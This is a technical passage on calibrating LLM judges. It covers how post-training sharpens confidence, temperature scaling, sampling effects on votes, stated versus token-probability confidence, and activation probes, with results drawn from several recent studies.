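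*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) extends this to a whole model. One can multiply the probability of every answer above some threshold by a factor s, then rescale so that all the probabilities add up to 1. If the model is overconfident about the answers above the threshold, an s slightly below 1 lowers the loss, and if it is underconfident, an s slightly above 1 does. Training should already have found such a simple improvement, so a well-trained model's average confidence above the threshold should be about right. This is a weaker property than a low expected calibration error (ECE), because it concerns a single threshold, and errors in different bins can cancel out. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), also cites theoretical work in which calibration is a by-product of minimizing log loss, but cautions that this work covers a different architecture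 and notion of calibration.

Reinforcement learning usually maximizes a reward instead. Suppose a judge gets a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and 70% of the replies in a group that look alike to it comply. If the judge answers "yes" with probability p, its expected reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

This rises in a straight line with p, so the best value of p is 1. A calibrated judge that says yes 70% of the time earns 0.58 on average, while one that always says yes earns 0.70.

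In practice, a penalty for drifting from the starting model often limits how far the probabilities move. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best trade-off for a yes/no verdict is

log-odds after = log-odds before + (reward for yes − reward for no) / β

In the example, the expected rewards for yes and no are 0.7 and 0.3. With β = 0.1, training therefore adds 4 to the log-odds. The next table applies the same calculation to three groups of replies, starting from a perfectly calibrated judge:

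| Share of replies that comply | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability after | Probability after a temperature of 5.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 2.41 | 0.917 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 4.85 | 0.992 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 10.20 | 0.99996 | 0.86 |

A single temperature corrects most of the distortion in this example, because the reward pushes hardest in the cases where the judge was already most confident. That may be why a temperature of 2.5 worked so well for Anthropic's models. But this idealized example assumes that the developer trained the model on this judging task until the reward could rise no further. Most post-training rewards good conversation, and its side effects on a judge's verdicts may be much less regular.

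There is some direct evidence that the type of loss affects calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral: the pretrained model, one tuned on instructions with log loss, and one then further trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better. Like the loss of the preference model trained on hard labels, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between two replies grows, so it has no minimum at a truthful probability. DPO was also the worst calibrated of the methods that *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compared on four-option questions.

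An older study, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), instead found that instruction tuning did most of the harm to calibration and that reinforcement learning from human feedback added little. Instruction tuning also minimizes log loss, so the choice of loss can't fully explain the harm. The harm grew as tuning went on, was worse with poorly distributed synthetic data, and was smaller with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. This looks like overfitting. A model that sees the same few thousand examples several times can memorize them, and the log loss on a memorized answer is lowest at a probability of 1. Log loss favors accurate probabilities on the training data, but repeated training on a small dataset doesn't ensure accurate probabilities on other data.

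Reinforcement learning doesn't have to ruin calibration either. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probability of a yes/no outcome and rewarded them with the logarithm of the probability they gave the actual outcome. This reward is log loss with the sign reversed, so it is highest on average when the probabilities are accurate. The ECE on synthetic data was 0.005 with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and 0.239 with GRPO, which many developers use to train reasoning models.

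GRPO samples several outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Without the division, the ECE was 0.002. A short calculation explains why the division matters. Suppose the outcome is yes 80% of the time and the model's predictions cluster around p. After a yes, the reward rises with p at a rate of 1/p, and after a no it falls at a rate of 1/(1 − p). At p = 0.8 the average pushes balance:

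0.8 × (1 / 0.8) = 0.2 × (1 / 0.2) = 1

The standard deviation of the rewards in a group is proportional to the same rates, so dividing by it cancels them. This leaves an upward push of 0.8 against a downward push of 0.2, so the prediction keeps rising past the true rate.

GRPO sharpened the probabilities and also made them worse at ranking cases. On the synthetic data, its AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.82 for the other algorithms, although accuracy was 0.75 for all of them. Rescaling with a temperature can't recover that difference, because it leaves the order of the predictions unchanged. On data from gene-editing experiments, where GRPO's ECE was 0.292 and the other methods' was at most 0.040, the AUROC differed by about 0.03.

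### How overconfident newer models are

*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of three instruction-tuned models on multiple-choice questions. It was 10.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, 16.7% for Qwen2.5 14B and 23.8% for Gemma 3 27B. The largest model had the highest error, but the three come from different companies, so this doesn't show that size is the reason. Fitting a single temperature on labelled questions reduced ECE to 1.5% for Llama and 2.3% for Qwen. ECE is an average, though, and Qwen's confidence was still off by about 11 points in its worst bin.

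Hu fitted temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0 to general-purpose models on safety benchmarks, and these are the closest comparable figures for judging. All were higher than the 2.5 that worked for Anthropic's 2022 models, but the tasks differ and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training.

Luo and colleagues also looked for where in the model the overconfidence arises. They converted the internal state after each layer into probabilities for the answer options, and compared each post-trained model with its pretrained version. When the two versions gave the same answer, their probabilities stayed close through the layers, and post-training mainly inflated the final confidence. When they gave different answers, their probabilities diverged sharply at a middle layer.

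Post-training can change a judge's answer as well as inflate its confidence, but only the inflated confidence is sharpening. The developer usually wants to keep the changed answers, since post-training generally improves them, but the judge's confidence in them may still be too high.

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) calibrates a post-trained model without labeled examples. It chooses the temperature that brings the post-trained model's confidence closest to the pretrained model's, using only the questions on which the two models agree. Suppose a pretrained judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.40 and the post-trained judge gives it 0.90. Raising the temperature moves 0.90 toward 0.50 but never below it, so the best temperature for this case alone is infinite. A handful of such disagreements would raise the fitted temperature and leave every other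 label too close to 0.5.

Discarding them wastes data, however, and the remaining cases may not be typical. Luo and colleagues keep them but match a different quantity, which is how evenly the model's support for its answer is spread over the later layers. Their method still produces a single temperature. The table shows the ECE in percent:

| Instruction-tuned model | Uncorrected | Matched on agreed questions | Matched on all questions |
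|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.7 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.8 | 16.8 | 5.2 |

This is attractive for a developer with thousands of unlabelled replies and an open judge, but it requires a pretrained version that can do the grading, which is doubtful for some rules. In the insurance cases that Purushothama and colleagues collected, the pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama was much worse than GPT-4 at predicting people's opinions. A judge that can barely do the task is a poor reference, even if it was well calibrated on exam questions.

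Some models are so confident that many of their probabilities round to 1, which removes the gradation between those cases. According to *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o mini returned a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. No temperature can separate cases that have the same value. If the interface also lists the losing answer, the logit margin may still distinguish them. For example, a "yes" with a log-probability of 0.0 and a "no" with −18 have a margin of 18, and another reply might have a margin of 25, even though the probability of yes rounds to 1 in both.

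In the same study, transforming the confidence scores before fitting a correction lowered the test ECE by an average of 28.2% compared with fitting the correction to the raw scores. The average ECE was then below 5% on most benchmarks, and GPT-4o's never exceeded 4.8%. The tied cases still have equal scores after the correction, however low the ECE.

### When one temperature is not enough

Temperature scales every logit margin by the same factor, so it can undo only sharpening that did the same. If post-training multiplied all of a hypothetical judge's margins by 2.5, a change in temperature could reverse it. If post-training also added 2 to each margin, perhaps because agreeable answers earned higher rewards, temperature could not remove that shift.

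| True compliance rate | Sharpened | Sharpened, then T = 2.5 | Sharpened and shifted | Sharpened and shifted, then T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.996 | 0.90 |

The temperature restores the sharpened probabilities perfectly. For the shifted judge, no other temperature would work either, because the three rows would need temperatures of 0.14, infinity and 3.9. The developer has to subtract the shift first and then divide, which means fitting two numbers instead of one. A few hundred labelled replies are usually enough to fit both, and if the second number clearly improves the fit on held-out replies, the judge leans toward one answer. (Contextual and batch calibration try to estimate such a shift without labels.)

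The way the prompt presents the reply can cause a shift like this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own output rather than the user's. They also note that reinforcement learning from human feedback can make models adjust their confidence to agree with the user. A judge could therefore give a reply a higher label if the prompt places it in the assistant's turn, or if the person asking seems to expect a "yes". Grading a small sample both ways would show how large the effect is.

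Neither a temperature nor a shift changes the order of the labels. So if post-training has made a judge rate a lecturing refusal above a plain one, neither will correct that mistake. Correcting it requires a different prompt, a different judge, or further training on labelled cases.

### The arithmetic of sampling temperature

The correction above is a calculation on stored probabilities. Sampling temperature uses the same formula, but the software applies it before it picks the judge's answer, so it determines how often each answer appears. If m is the logit margin, the probability of "yes" at temperature T is

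p_T = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T))

If a judge outputs a probability of 0.80, the odds are 4 to 1. A sampling temperature of 0.5 squares those odds to 16 to 1, and a temperature of 2 reduces them to their square root, 2 to 1.

| Probability at T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.7 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.81 |

At a temperature of 0, the software simply takes the most likely token, and all three of these judges say yes every time.

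The formula is exact when each answer is a single token. If an answer has several spellings, the temperature acts on each spelling separately, and at low temperatures the answer whose probability is more widely split gets less than the formula gives. In the first section's example, "Yes", "yes" and " Yes" had probabilities of 0.52, 0.20 and 0.08, and the two spellings of no had 0.14 and 0.01. At a temperature of 0.5, applying the formula to the total log-odds gives yes a probability of 0.97, but squaring each spelling's probability, adding the squares for each answer and normalizing gives 0.94.

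The effect can reverse a verdict. Suppose three spellings of yes have a probability of 0.20 each and "No" has 0.35. The soft label favors yes by 0.60 to 0.35, but at a temperature of 0 the judge answers "No", the most likely single token. An instruction that fixes the spelling of the answer makes a reversal less likely.

Temperature can also change the average rating. On the scale from 1 to 5, the refusal to help with a partner's email account had a most likely rating of 4 and an expected score of 3.63. The average of sampled ratings tends toward 3.75 at a temperature of 0.5 and toward 3.43 at a temperature of 2. Higher temperatures pull the average toward 3, the middle of the scale, and lower ones pull it toward the most likely rating. For this reply the shift is small compared with the spread between ratings, but it's a systematic error, so more samples don't remove it.

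### Votes as estimates of a probability

If an interface doesn't return token probabilities, a developer can ask the judge the same question several times and use the share of "yes" answers as the soft label, as the G-Eval team did for ratings from GPT-4. The share estimates the probability of "yes" at the sampling temperature, which is the model's own probability only if the temperature is 1.

Ten votes give a rough estimate. If the judge's probability is 0.80 and the temperature is 1, the standard error is

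√(0.80 × 0.20 / 10) = 0.126

At a temperature of 0.5, the share of yes votes varies less, with a standard error of 0.074. However, it now averages 0.94, and its typical distance from 0.80 (the root mean squared error) rises to 0.16. All ten votes are yes 55% of the time, compared with 11% at a temperature of 1. A developer who lowers the temperature to get more consistent votes therefore gets a worse estimate of the probability, and the consistency makes that estimate look more reliable than it is.

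If the temperature T is known, multiplying the log-odds of the vote share by T estimates the original log-odds. For example, nine yes votes out of ten at a temperature of 0.7 give an estimated original probability of 0.82. This correction fails when the votes are unanimous, because the log-odds are then infinite, and unanimous votes are common at low temperatures. At a temperature of 0, the original probability can't be recovered from the votes.

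A cutoff on unlikely tokens causes a similar loss. With top-p sampling, the software samples only from the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their total probability reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a judge that gives yes 0.95 and no 0.05 will never answer no. Votes meant to estimate a probability should use a temperature of 1 and no such cutoff.

Reading the token probabilities avoids the sampling noise, but the temperature setting can still distort them if the interface returns log-probabilities computed after dividing the logits by T. To check, a developer can send the same short prompt at temperatures of 1 and 0.5 and compare the logit margins for the first token of the answer. If the margin doubles at 0.5, the interface divides by T first, and multiplying each returned margin by T recovers the original. If the margin stays the same, the returned values come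 from before the division. Setting the temperature to 1 for all grading calls avoids the problem.

The arithmetic also applies only if the judge answers without reasoning first. If it reasons first, the temperature affects every word of the reasoning, so the vote share is no longer a simple transformation of one probability. A high temperature may also make the reasoning worse, as Lee and colleagues suspected.

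Post-training also makes votes more uniform, even at a temperature of 1. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) reports this for models that solve formal reasoning problems. Before DPO, a 4-billion-parameter model found at least one correct answer in four attempts on 97.0% of problems, but all four attempts were correct on only 64.1%. After DPO, all four were correct on 91.7%. DPO had mostly concentrated probability on correct answers that the model could already find. This is a clear improvement for problems with a checkable answer, but when human readers disagree about a reply, four identical verdicts from a judge would hide that disagreement.

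### Temperature in studies of judges

Experiments with judges have mostly measured written scores or verdicts, not token probabilities. They fit the arithmetic reasonably well.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier work by Stureborg and colleagues and by Haldar and Hockenmaier, in which judges repeated the same verdict more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0 but as little as 70% of the time at 1. If the 70% is the chance that two runs agree, and the judge's more likely verdict has the same probability in every case, that probability is about 0.82, since 0.82² + 0.18² is about 0.70. At a temperature of 0.5, two runs of the same judge would agree 91% of the time. High agreement between runs can therefore come from the temperature setting alone, so it is not evidence that the judge's underlying probability for its verdict is close to 1.

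Getting the same verdict repeatedly at a temperature of 0 is not evidence that the verdict is accurate, because each run can repeat the same bias. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges at this temperature, collecting about 541,000 judgments. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a test-retest reliability above 0.95, where 1 means identical verdicts in every run, yet both were strongly biased by the order of the replies. When the judges saw each pair in both orders, Qwen preferred the reply in one position at a rate 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge.

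In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. Each model scored every essay at least three times at a temperature of 0.7, and some essays again at 0 to measure how much of the variation came from sampling. Most of the variation between repeats came from the temperature, so averaging repeated scores mainly removed noise that the setting had introduced. One or two scores per essay were enough for good reproducibility (a coefficient of at least 0.80, where 1 is perfect).

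The averages were stable but no more accurate, because the judges' main fault was a difference in severity. On the Portuguese essays, scored from 0 to 1000, the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average, although all the judges' scores correlated similarly with human scores (between 0.47 and 0.56). Switching to another version of a model moved the scores by up to 133 points. Averaging more samples can't correct such an offset, for the same reason that a temperature can't correct a shift in the logit margin.

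Sunkavalli found that calibrating a judge on 30 to 100 human-scored essays was enough to remove most of the error that calibration could remove. In the worst case, the share of essays that a judge wrongly failed at a fixed cutoff dropped from 56% to 10%. A developer who keeps replies above a fixed compliance score has the same problem and can also use human scores to calibrate each version of each judge separately.

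Judging sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, is closer to judging compliance with a behavior rule. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrote neutral replies step by step to be more or less sycophantic, which gave seven levels. A judge then scored the replies at three sampling temperatures. The variance of the scores for a single reply grew about tenfold across the three temperatures, or roughly threefold in standard deviation, but the rank correlation between the judge's mean score and the intended level stayed near 0.88.

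This shows that sampling noise need not disturb the ranking, but the test conditions were favorable. The correlation uses mean scores, and averaging removes much of the noise. The levels were also far apart by design, since the model had exaggerated the behavior up to three times over. A developer who calls the judge once per reply, on ordinary replies that differ by one flattering sentence, has to detect much smaller differences without averaging to reduce the noise.

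Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, also report that temperature made little difference. They asked judges to compare six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time and in both orders, and measured how often the verdict on a pair depended on the order. This rate barely changed with temperature. One likely reason is that much of the inconsistency comes from position bias, because a judge that always prefers the first answer is inconsistent at any temperature. In a sample of 1,120 pairs, Llama 3 8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25.3%.

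Their result is also an average over many questions, and averages vary much less than single labels. Feng and colleagues calculate that the standard deviation of the inconsistency rate is at most 0.087 for a single question and at most 0.0034 for the mean over all 650. A developer who compares two assistants by their average compliance can therefore tolerate a sampling temperature that would be a poor choice for deciding which individual replies to keep.

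## Token probabilities against stated confidence

A judge can also write its confidence as a number, which researchers call verbalized confidence. Given the reply that refuses to help with a partner's email account and then lectures the user, it might answer "Complies: no. Confidence: 80." The 80 applies to "no", so the soft label for "complies" is 0.20. This method works with any judge that returns text, including one that reasons at length before its verdict.

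Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that token probabilities are the only confidence signal a model always produces, since a developer has to ask the model to state its confidence. They also warn that a model can be well calibrated on one signal and badly on the other.

### An unsettled dispute

In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that for models tuned on human feedback, stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated from sampled answers, as Kim and Kang recount in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026). In 2024, Miao Xiong and colleagues found that stated confidence was usually too high. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), most of the numbers in their study were multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%. Asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, reduced the calibration error.

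The two findings are compatible, because stated confidence can be too high and still be closer to the truth than token probabilities. Later work didn't settle which is more accurate. *I-CALM* (2026) cites research in which reinforcement learning from human feedback further inflated stated confidence. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models trained with reinforcement learning gave poor stated confidence estimates, usually worse than those from their token probabilities.

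Round numbers also leave many replies tied. If the judge writes "yes, 95" for 3,000 of 10,000 replies, its labels don't identify the best 1,000. Token probabilities tie less often. Gulati and Wunder counted 144 distinct yes-probabilities among Gemma 3's 1,319 verdicts on grade-school mathematics and 1,686 among Llama 3.1's 4,466 verdicts on harder problems.

### Both signals from the same judges

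In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) collected token probabilities and stated confidence from the same two open models, which compared pairs of replies to 1,000 prompts. For stated confidence, the models wrote the probability that reply B was better. For token probabilities, they chose A or B, and the team normalized the probabilities of the two letters. The target was the share of ten votes that went to B. Gemini 2.5 Flash cast all the votes, playing a randomly chosen persona each time, so the study measures calibration to simulated people.

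| Source of the label | Gemma 2 9B, ECE | Gemma 2 9B, Brier | Qwen2.5 7B, ECE | Qwen2.5 7B, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, no reasoning | 0.118 | 0.162 | 0.185 | 0.228 |
| Stated after reasoning | 0.087 | 0.145 | 0.169 | 0.197 |
| Share of 30 votes | 0.137 | 0.151 | 0.208 | 0.221 |
| Token probabilities | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.210 | 0.213 |
| Token probabilities, fitted temperature | 0.083 | 0.122 | 0.153 | 0.165 |
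| Stated, after training for it | 0.088 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.110 |

Stated confidence after reasoning had a lower ECE than the raw token probabilities for both judges. But the token probabilities matched the majority's favorite slightly more often (80.7% against 78.9% for Gemma), and for Gemma they also had the lower Brier score. Fitting one temperature on labelled pairs gave the token probabilities a lower ECE and Brier score than stated confidence.

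That last step gave the token probabilities an advantage, because only they were corrected with labelled data. Temperature scaling also works on stated confidence, provided that a developer first changes a stated 100 to something like 99. The table doesn't show how well stated confidence would have done with the same correction.

The last row shows results for judges that Li and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning to write a probability, using a reward based on the Brier score. Training this way on 50,000 prompts with one vote each worked better than ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 prompts with ten votes each, the same total number of votes. A developer with a limited labelling budget might therefore do well to label many different replies once each, but the two experiments also differed in training method.

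### A warning and a debate in the prompt

*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026), a study of up to 18 models, makes the strongest recent case for stated confidence. In the baseline prompt, Hsiao asks for True or False and a confidence from 0 to 100, and describes what each range of confidence means. The full prompt adds two components.

One is a warning that includes the sentence "You have been consistently overconfident in past evaluations" and an instruction to look for reasons the judge might be wrong. It also includes a statement that the judge is especially overconfident when it answers False, and an instruction to consider a reading that would make the claim true.

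The other is a debate within a single reply. The judge argues for True, then for False, and then decides after weighing both arguments. For the email refusal, it would first defend the closing advice as kind and then criticize it as preachy.

Hsiao tested the prompt on AggreFact, where a judge decides whether a source document supports a claim. The test used 300 examples from each of nine datasets. The calibration error in the next table is ECE, computed with the same number of cases in each bin. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on true and false claims. All figures are percentages.

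| Judge | Calibration error: baseline | With warning | With warning and debate | Balanced accuracy: baseline | With warning and debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 81.3 | 80.2 |
| o1 | 11.0 | 7.4 | 5.8 | 80.6 | 79.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.2 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 81.7 | 79.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.4 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 81.3 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 12.9 | 13.5 | 80.7 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 7.6 | 82.4 | 83.0 |
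| GPT-5.4 | 12.7 | 7.1 | 9.1 | 81.3 | 81.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 80.9 | 82.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2 | 7.5 | 8.1 | 81.5 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1 | 11.9 | 11.2 | 83.3 | 83.0 |

The full prompt lowered the calibration error of all ten judges. The five older judges, listed first in the table, lost 1.1 to 2.7 points of accuracy. Four of the five newer ones gained at most about a point, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 0.3. Hsiao calls the groups pre-2025 and post-2025, but the split falls within 2025. The older group includes GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in April and June 2025, and the newer group includes GPT-5.2, released that December.

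Nearly all of the calibration gain came from the warning. The warning alone cut calibration error by an average of 4.5 points for the older judges and 3.6 for the newer ones, while the debate alone changed it by 0.2 points or less. Adding the debate to the warning made calibration significantly worse for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, by about two points each, though GPT-5.4's accuracy rose by 1.3 points. A developer who cares mainly about calibration could leave out the debate.

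The newer judges kept their accuracy but weren't better calibrated. With the full prompt, the average error was 6.7% for the older group and 7.9% for the newer one. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each had about half the error of GPT-5.4.

Hsiao also measured how evenly the labels covered the range from 0 to 1. With the share of labels in each of B equal bins written as q, the measure is

Spread = (√q₁ + √q₂ + … + √q_B) / √B

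With ten bins, spread is 1 if every bin holds the same share of scores and 0.32 if one bin holds them all. Spread rose for every judge, including from 53.5% to 86.9% for GPT-4.1. A wider spread helps when it separates scores that were identical, but on a dataset where almost every reply plainly complies, good labels should cluster near 1.

A developer should examine the prompt's warning carefully before using the prompt for behavior rules. The warning tells every judge that it has been overconfident, whether or not that is true for the rule at hand. Suppose a judge is right 98% of the time on a simple rule and states an average confidence of 97. If the warning lowers that average to 85, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 1 point to 13.

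The sentence about False is riskier. It addresses Sonnet 4.5's tendency on AggreFact to be especially overconfident that claims were unsupported. In a compliance prompt, False would mean "breaks the rule", so the sentence would make the judge look for a charitable reading of every violation, and a filter based on its labels could let more bad replies through. The developer could use a small labelled sample to check whether the judge errs towards True or False, and then drop or reverse the sentence.

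The confidence scale also needs to change, because Hsiao's descriptions go as low as "Below 25", but a judge that is less than 50% confident in one of two answers should choose the other. If the judge answers "no" with 40% confidence, the usual conversion gives a 0.60 probability that the reply complies, which contradicts the verdict. Asking the judge directly for the probability that the reply complies avoids this.

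### Has stated confidence overtaken token probabilities?

Hsiao concludes that it has, on OpenAI's newer models. The evidence is a comparison with G-Eval, which averages ratings weighted by their token probabilities. The AggreFact results can't support this conclusion, because they compare stated confidence under two different prompts.

This comparison used news summaries from SummEval, which experts had rated for coherence, relevance and consistency with the article. The experts agreed most on consistency (0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), less on coherence (0.55) and least on relevance (0.40). For each judge and method, Hsiao correlated the judge's scores with the experts' ratings on each criterion. The slope of a line through those three correlations shows how much the correlation falls as the criteria become more subjective.

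G-Eval had the flatter slope with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but stated confidence had the flatter slope with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average correlation between stated confidence and the experts' ratings rose from each GPT model to the next, while G-Eval's went up and down.

A flat slope is an odd goal, though. A method that correlates with the experts at 0.20 on all three criteria has a flat slope, but it is worse than one that correlates at 0.50, 0.40 and 0.35. We should also expect some slope even from a perfect judge, because the experts' ratings are noisier where they disagree, and no judge can predict noise. The rise in average correlation is better evidence, but it doesn't measure calibration.

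When Hsiao measured disagreement for each example, the full prompt reduced sensitivity to subjectivity only modestly. On 800 items from HelpSteer2, a set of assistant replies rated by crowdworkers, the slope for stated confidence fell from 0.280 to 0.258, a statistically significant difference.

The judges in the two methods also answered different questions. G-Eval's judge gave a rating, while the other judge answered True or False and stated its confidence. Only the second judge received the warning and the debate. Results with the baseline prompt for stated confidence, which included neither, also improved across the GPT models, so the extra instructions can't fully explain the results, but the change of question might.

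The two newer GPT models also return only five alternative tokens instead of 20, which probably mattered little with five possible ratings. Gulati and Wunder found that reading only the top 20 tokens changed the AUROC of their yes-probability by less than 0.0001, but they didn't test a limit of five.

A fairer test would ask one judge the same True/False question about a behavior rule, with the same warning, and record both the token probability and a stated confidence. It would then fit the same kind of correction to both measures, using the same labelled replies, and compare their Brier scores and AUROC on new replies. Until someone runs this test on current models, Hsiao's study is good evidence that a warning improves stated confidence, but weak evidence that stated confidence beats token probabilities.

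### Where the token probability is read

Such a test would also have to fix the text before the answer. Kim and Kang show how much this matters. They tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, for 20 settings in total. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence in the same output. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the correctness label fixed, and computed the answer's token probability in different contexts.

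The bare context contained only the question and "Answer:", while the original context contained the full prompt that had elicited a guess and a probability. For an answer of several tokens, the score was the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities.

| Signal | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability, bare context | 0.309 | 0.568 |
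| Token probability, original context | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence appears to rank answers better than token probabilities read in the bare context, but worse than those read in the original context. The signal with the higher AUROC changed between the two contexts in 8 of the 20 settings, counting only clear cases.

Despite the nearly identical ECE values, the models' confidence changed even more. The average token probability was 0.149 in the bare context and 0.732 in the original one, so the models went from underconfident to overconfident. A temperature fitted in one context would be useless in the other.

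Most of the change came from adding an instruction to give only a short guess, which made the two signals' AUROCs almost equal. Moving "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply made little difference. An answer such as a person's name can take many forms, and a bare question doesn't specify that the model should give only the name.

A judge that answers with one word is less exposed to this problem. When Kim and Kang used multiple-choice questions with a letter as the answer, the AUROC gap moved by only 0.043 on average, and which signal was better never changed. But for one of the five models, the ECE gap moved by 0.148 on one dataset and 0.343 on the other. For a compliance judge, it is safer to read the token probability in the exact prompt and chat format that produce its verdicts, and to fit any correction in that same prompt and format.

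Kim and Kang also tested stated confidence on answers the model hadn't written, which is closer to what a judge does. They inserted an answer into the prompt and let the model write only the probability. The model gave a correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. It gave the correct answer less confidence in 22% of the pairs and the same in 46%. With ties counted as half, the correct answer ranked higher 55% of the time, just above the 50% expected by chance.

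On trivia questions with several accepted spellings, the models also gave the reference spelling 0.114 more confidence than another accepted one. A compliance judge might likewise score refusals higher when they are phrased the way it would phrase them. The models tested were small and did not use reasoning, and a large judge would probably separate right answers from wrong ones much better.

### What a stated number measures

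When a model writes "80" as its confidence, the number could reflect the probability of its answer tokens or a separate assessment of the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) investigates which explanation is right. Hsiao and *I-CALM* both cite mechanistic evidence for the second explanation, that stated confidence reflects a richer evaluation of the answer than token probability does.

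In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), Kumaran let models abstain after they had answered and stated their confidence. In four models that don't reason before answering, stated confidence predicted whether the model would stand by its answer substantially better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Calibrated token probabilities were more closely tied to correctness. The pattern for stated confidence also held in four reasoning models, on benchmarks that included very hard questions.

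Kumaran also shifted the activations of one model, Gemma 4, along a direction specific to stated confidence. This changed how often the model abstained, which suggests that its stated confidence and its decision to abstain depend on the same internal state.

If this carries over to judges, the 95 in "complies, 95" would partly measure how readily the judge passes the reply. Such scores would still help decide which verdicts to send for human review, because a verdict the judge gives less readily is worth checking, but they would be poor estimates of the compliance rate. The parallel is a guess, because these models were assessing their own answers to questions, whereas a judge grades somebody else's text against a rule.

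### Reading confidence from the judge's activations

Instead of using token probabilities or stated confidence, a developer who runs an open model can train a probe on the model's internal activations. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues did this in *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) for judges that reason before choosing the better of two replies. The probe is a linear regression on the activations at the last token. It predicts whether the judge's verdict is correct and is trained to minimize the Brier score.

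They trained the probe on PPE, a dataset of human preferences and of pairs in which one reply is objectively correct. Some of those pairs test whether a reply follows explicit instructions, which is close to rule compliance. They then tested the probe on new PPE pairs and on two benchmarks not used in training, JudgeBench and RewardBench. The table compares the probe's ECE with the ECE of stated confidence and of the share of ten votes that went to the most common verdict.

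| Test pairs | Llama 70B: stated | Votes | Probe | Qwen 32B: stated | Votes | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| PPE, preference | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probe was clearly best on correctness and on JudgeBench, and it needed one run of the judge, while voting needed ten. It was the worst method on RewardBench for both judges. Radharapu and colleagues explain that RewardBench is easy, so the judges' usual overconfidence is justified there. Hsiao's warning would likewise appear most helpful on a hard task and could do harm on an easy one.

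The comparison favors the probe in one respect, because the probe was trained on labelled pairs while stated confidence and votes were left uncorrected. Using the same labels to correct the stated confidence would have narrowed the gap on PPE, perhaps by a lot. The study also has no token-probability baseline. Radharapu and colleagues argue that corrections designed for a single output token don't apply to judges that write long reasoning.

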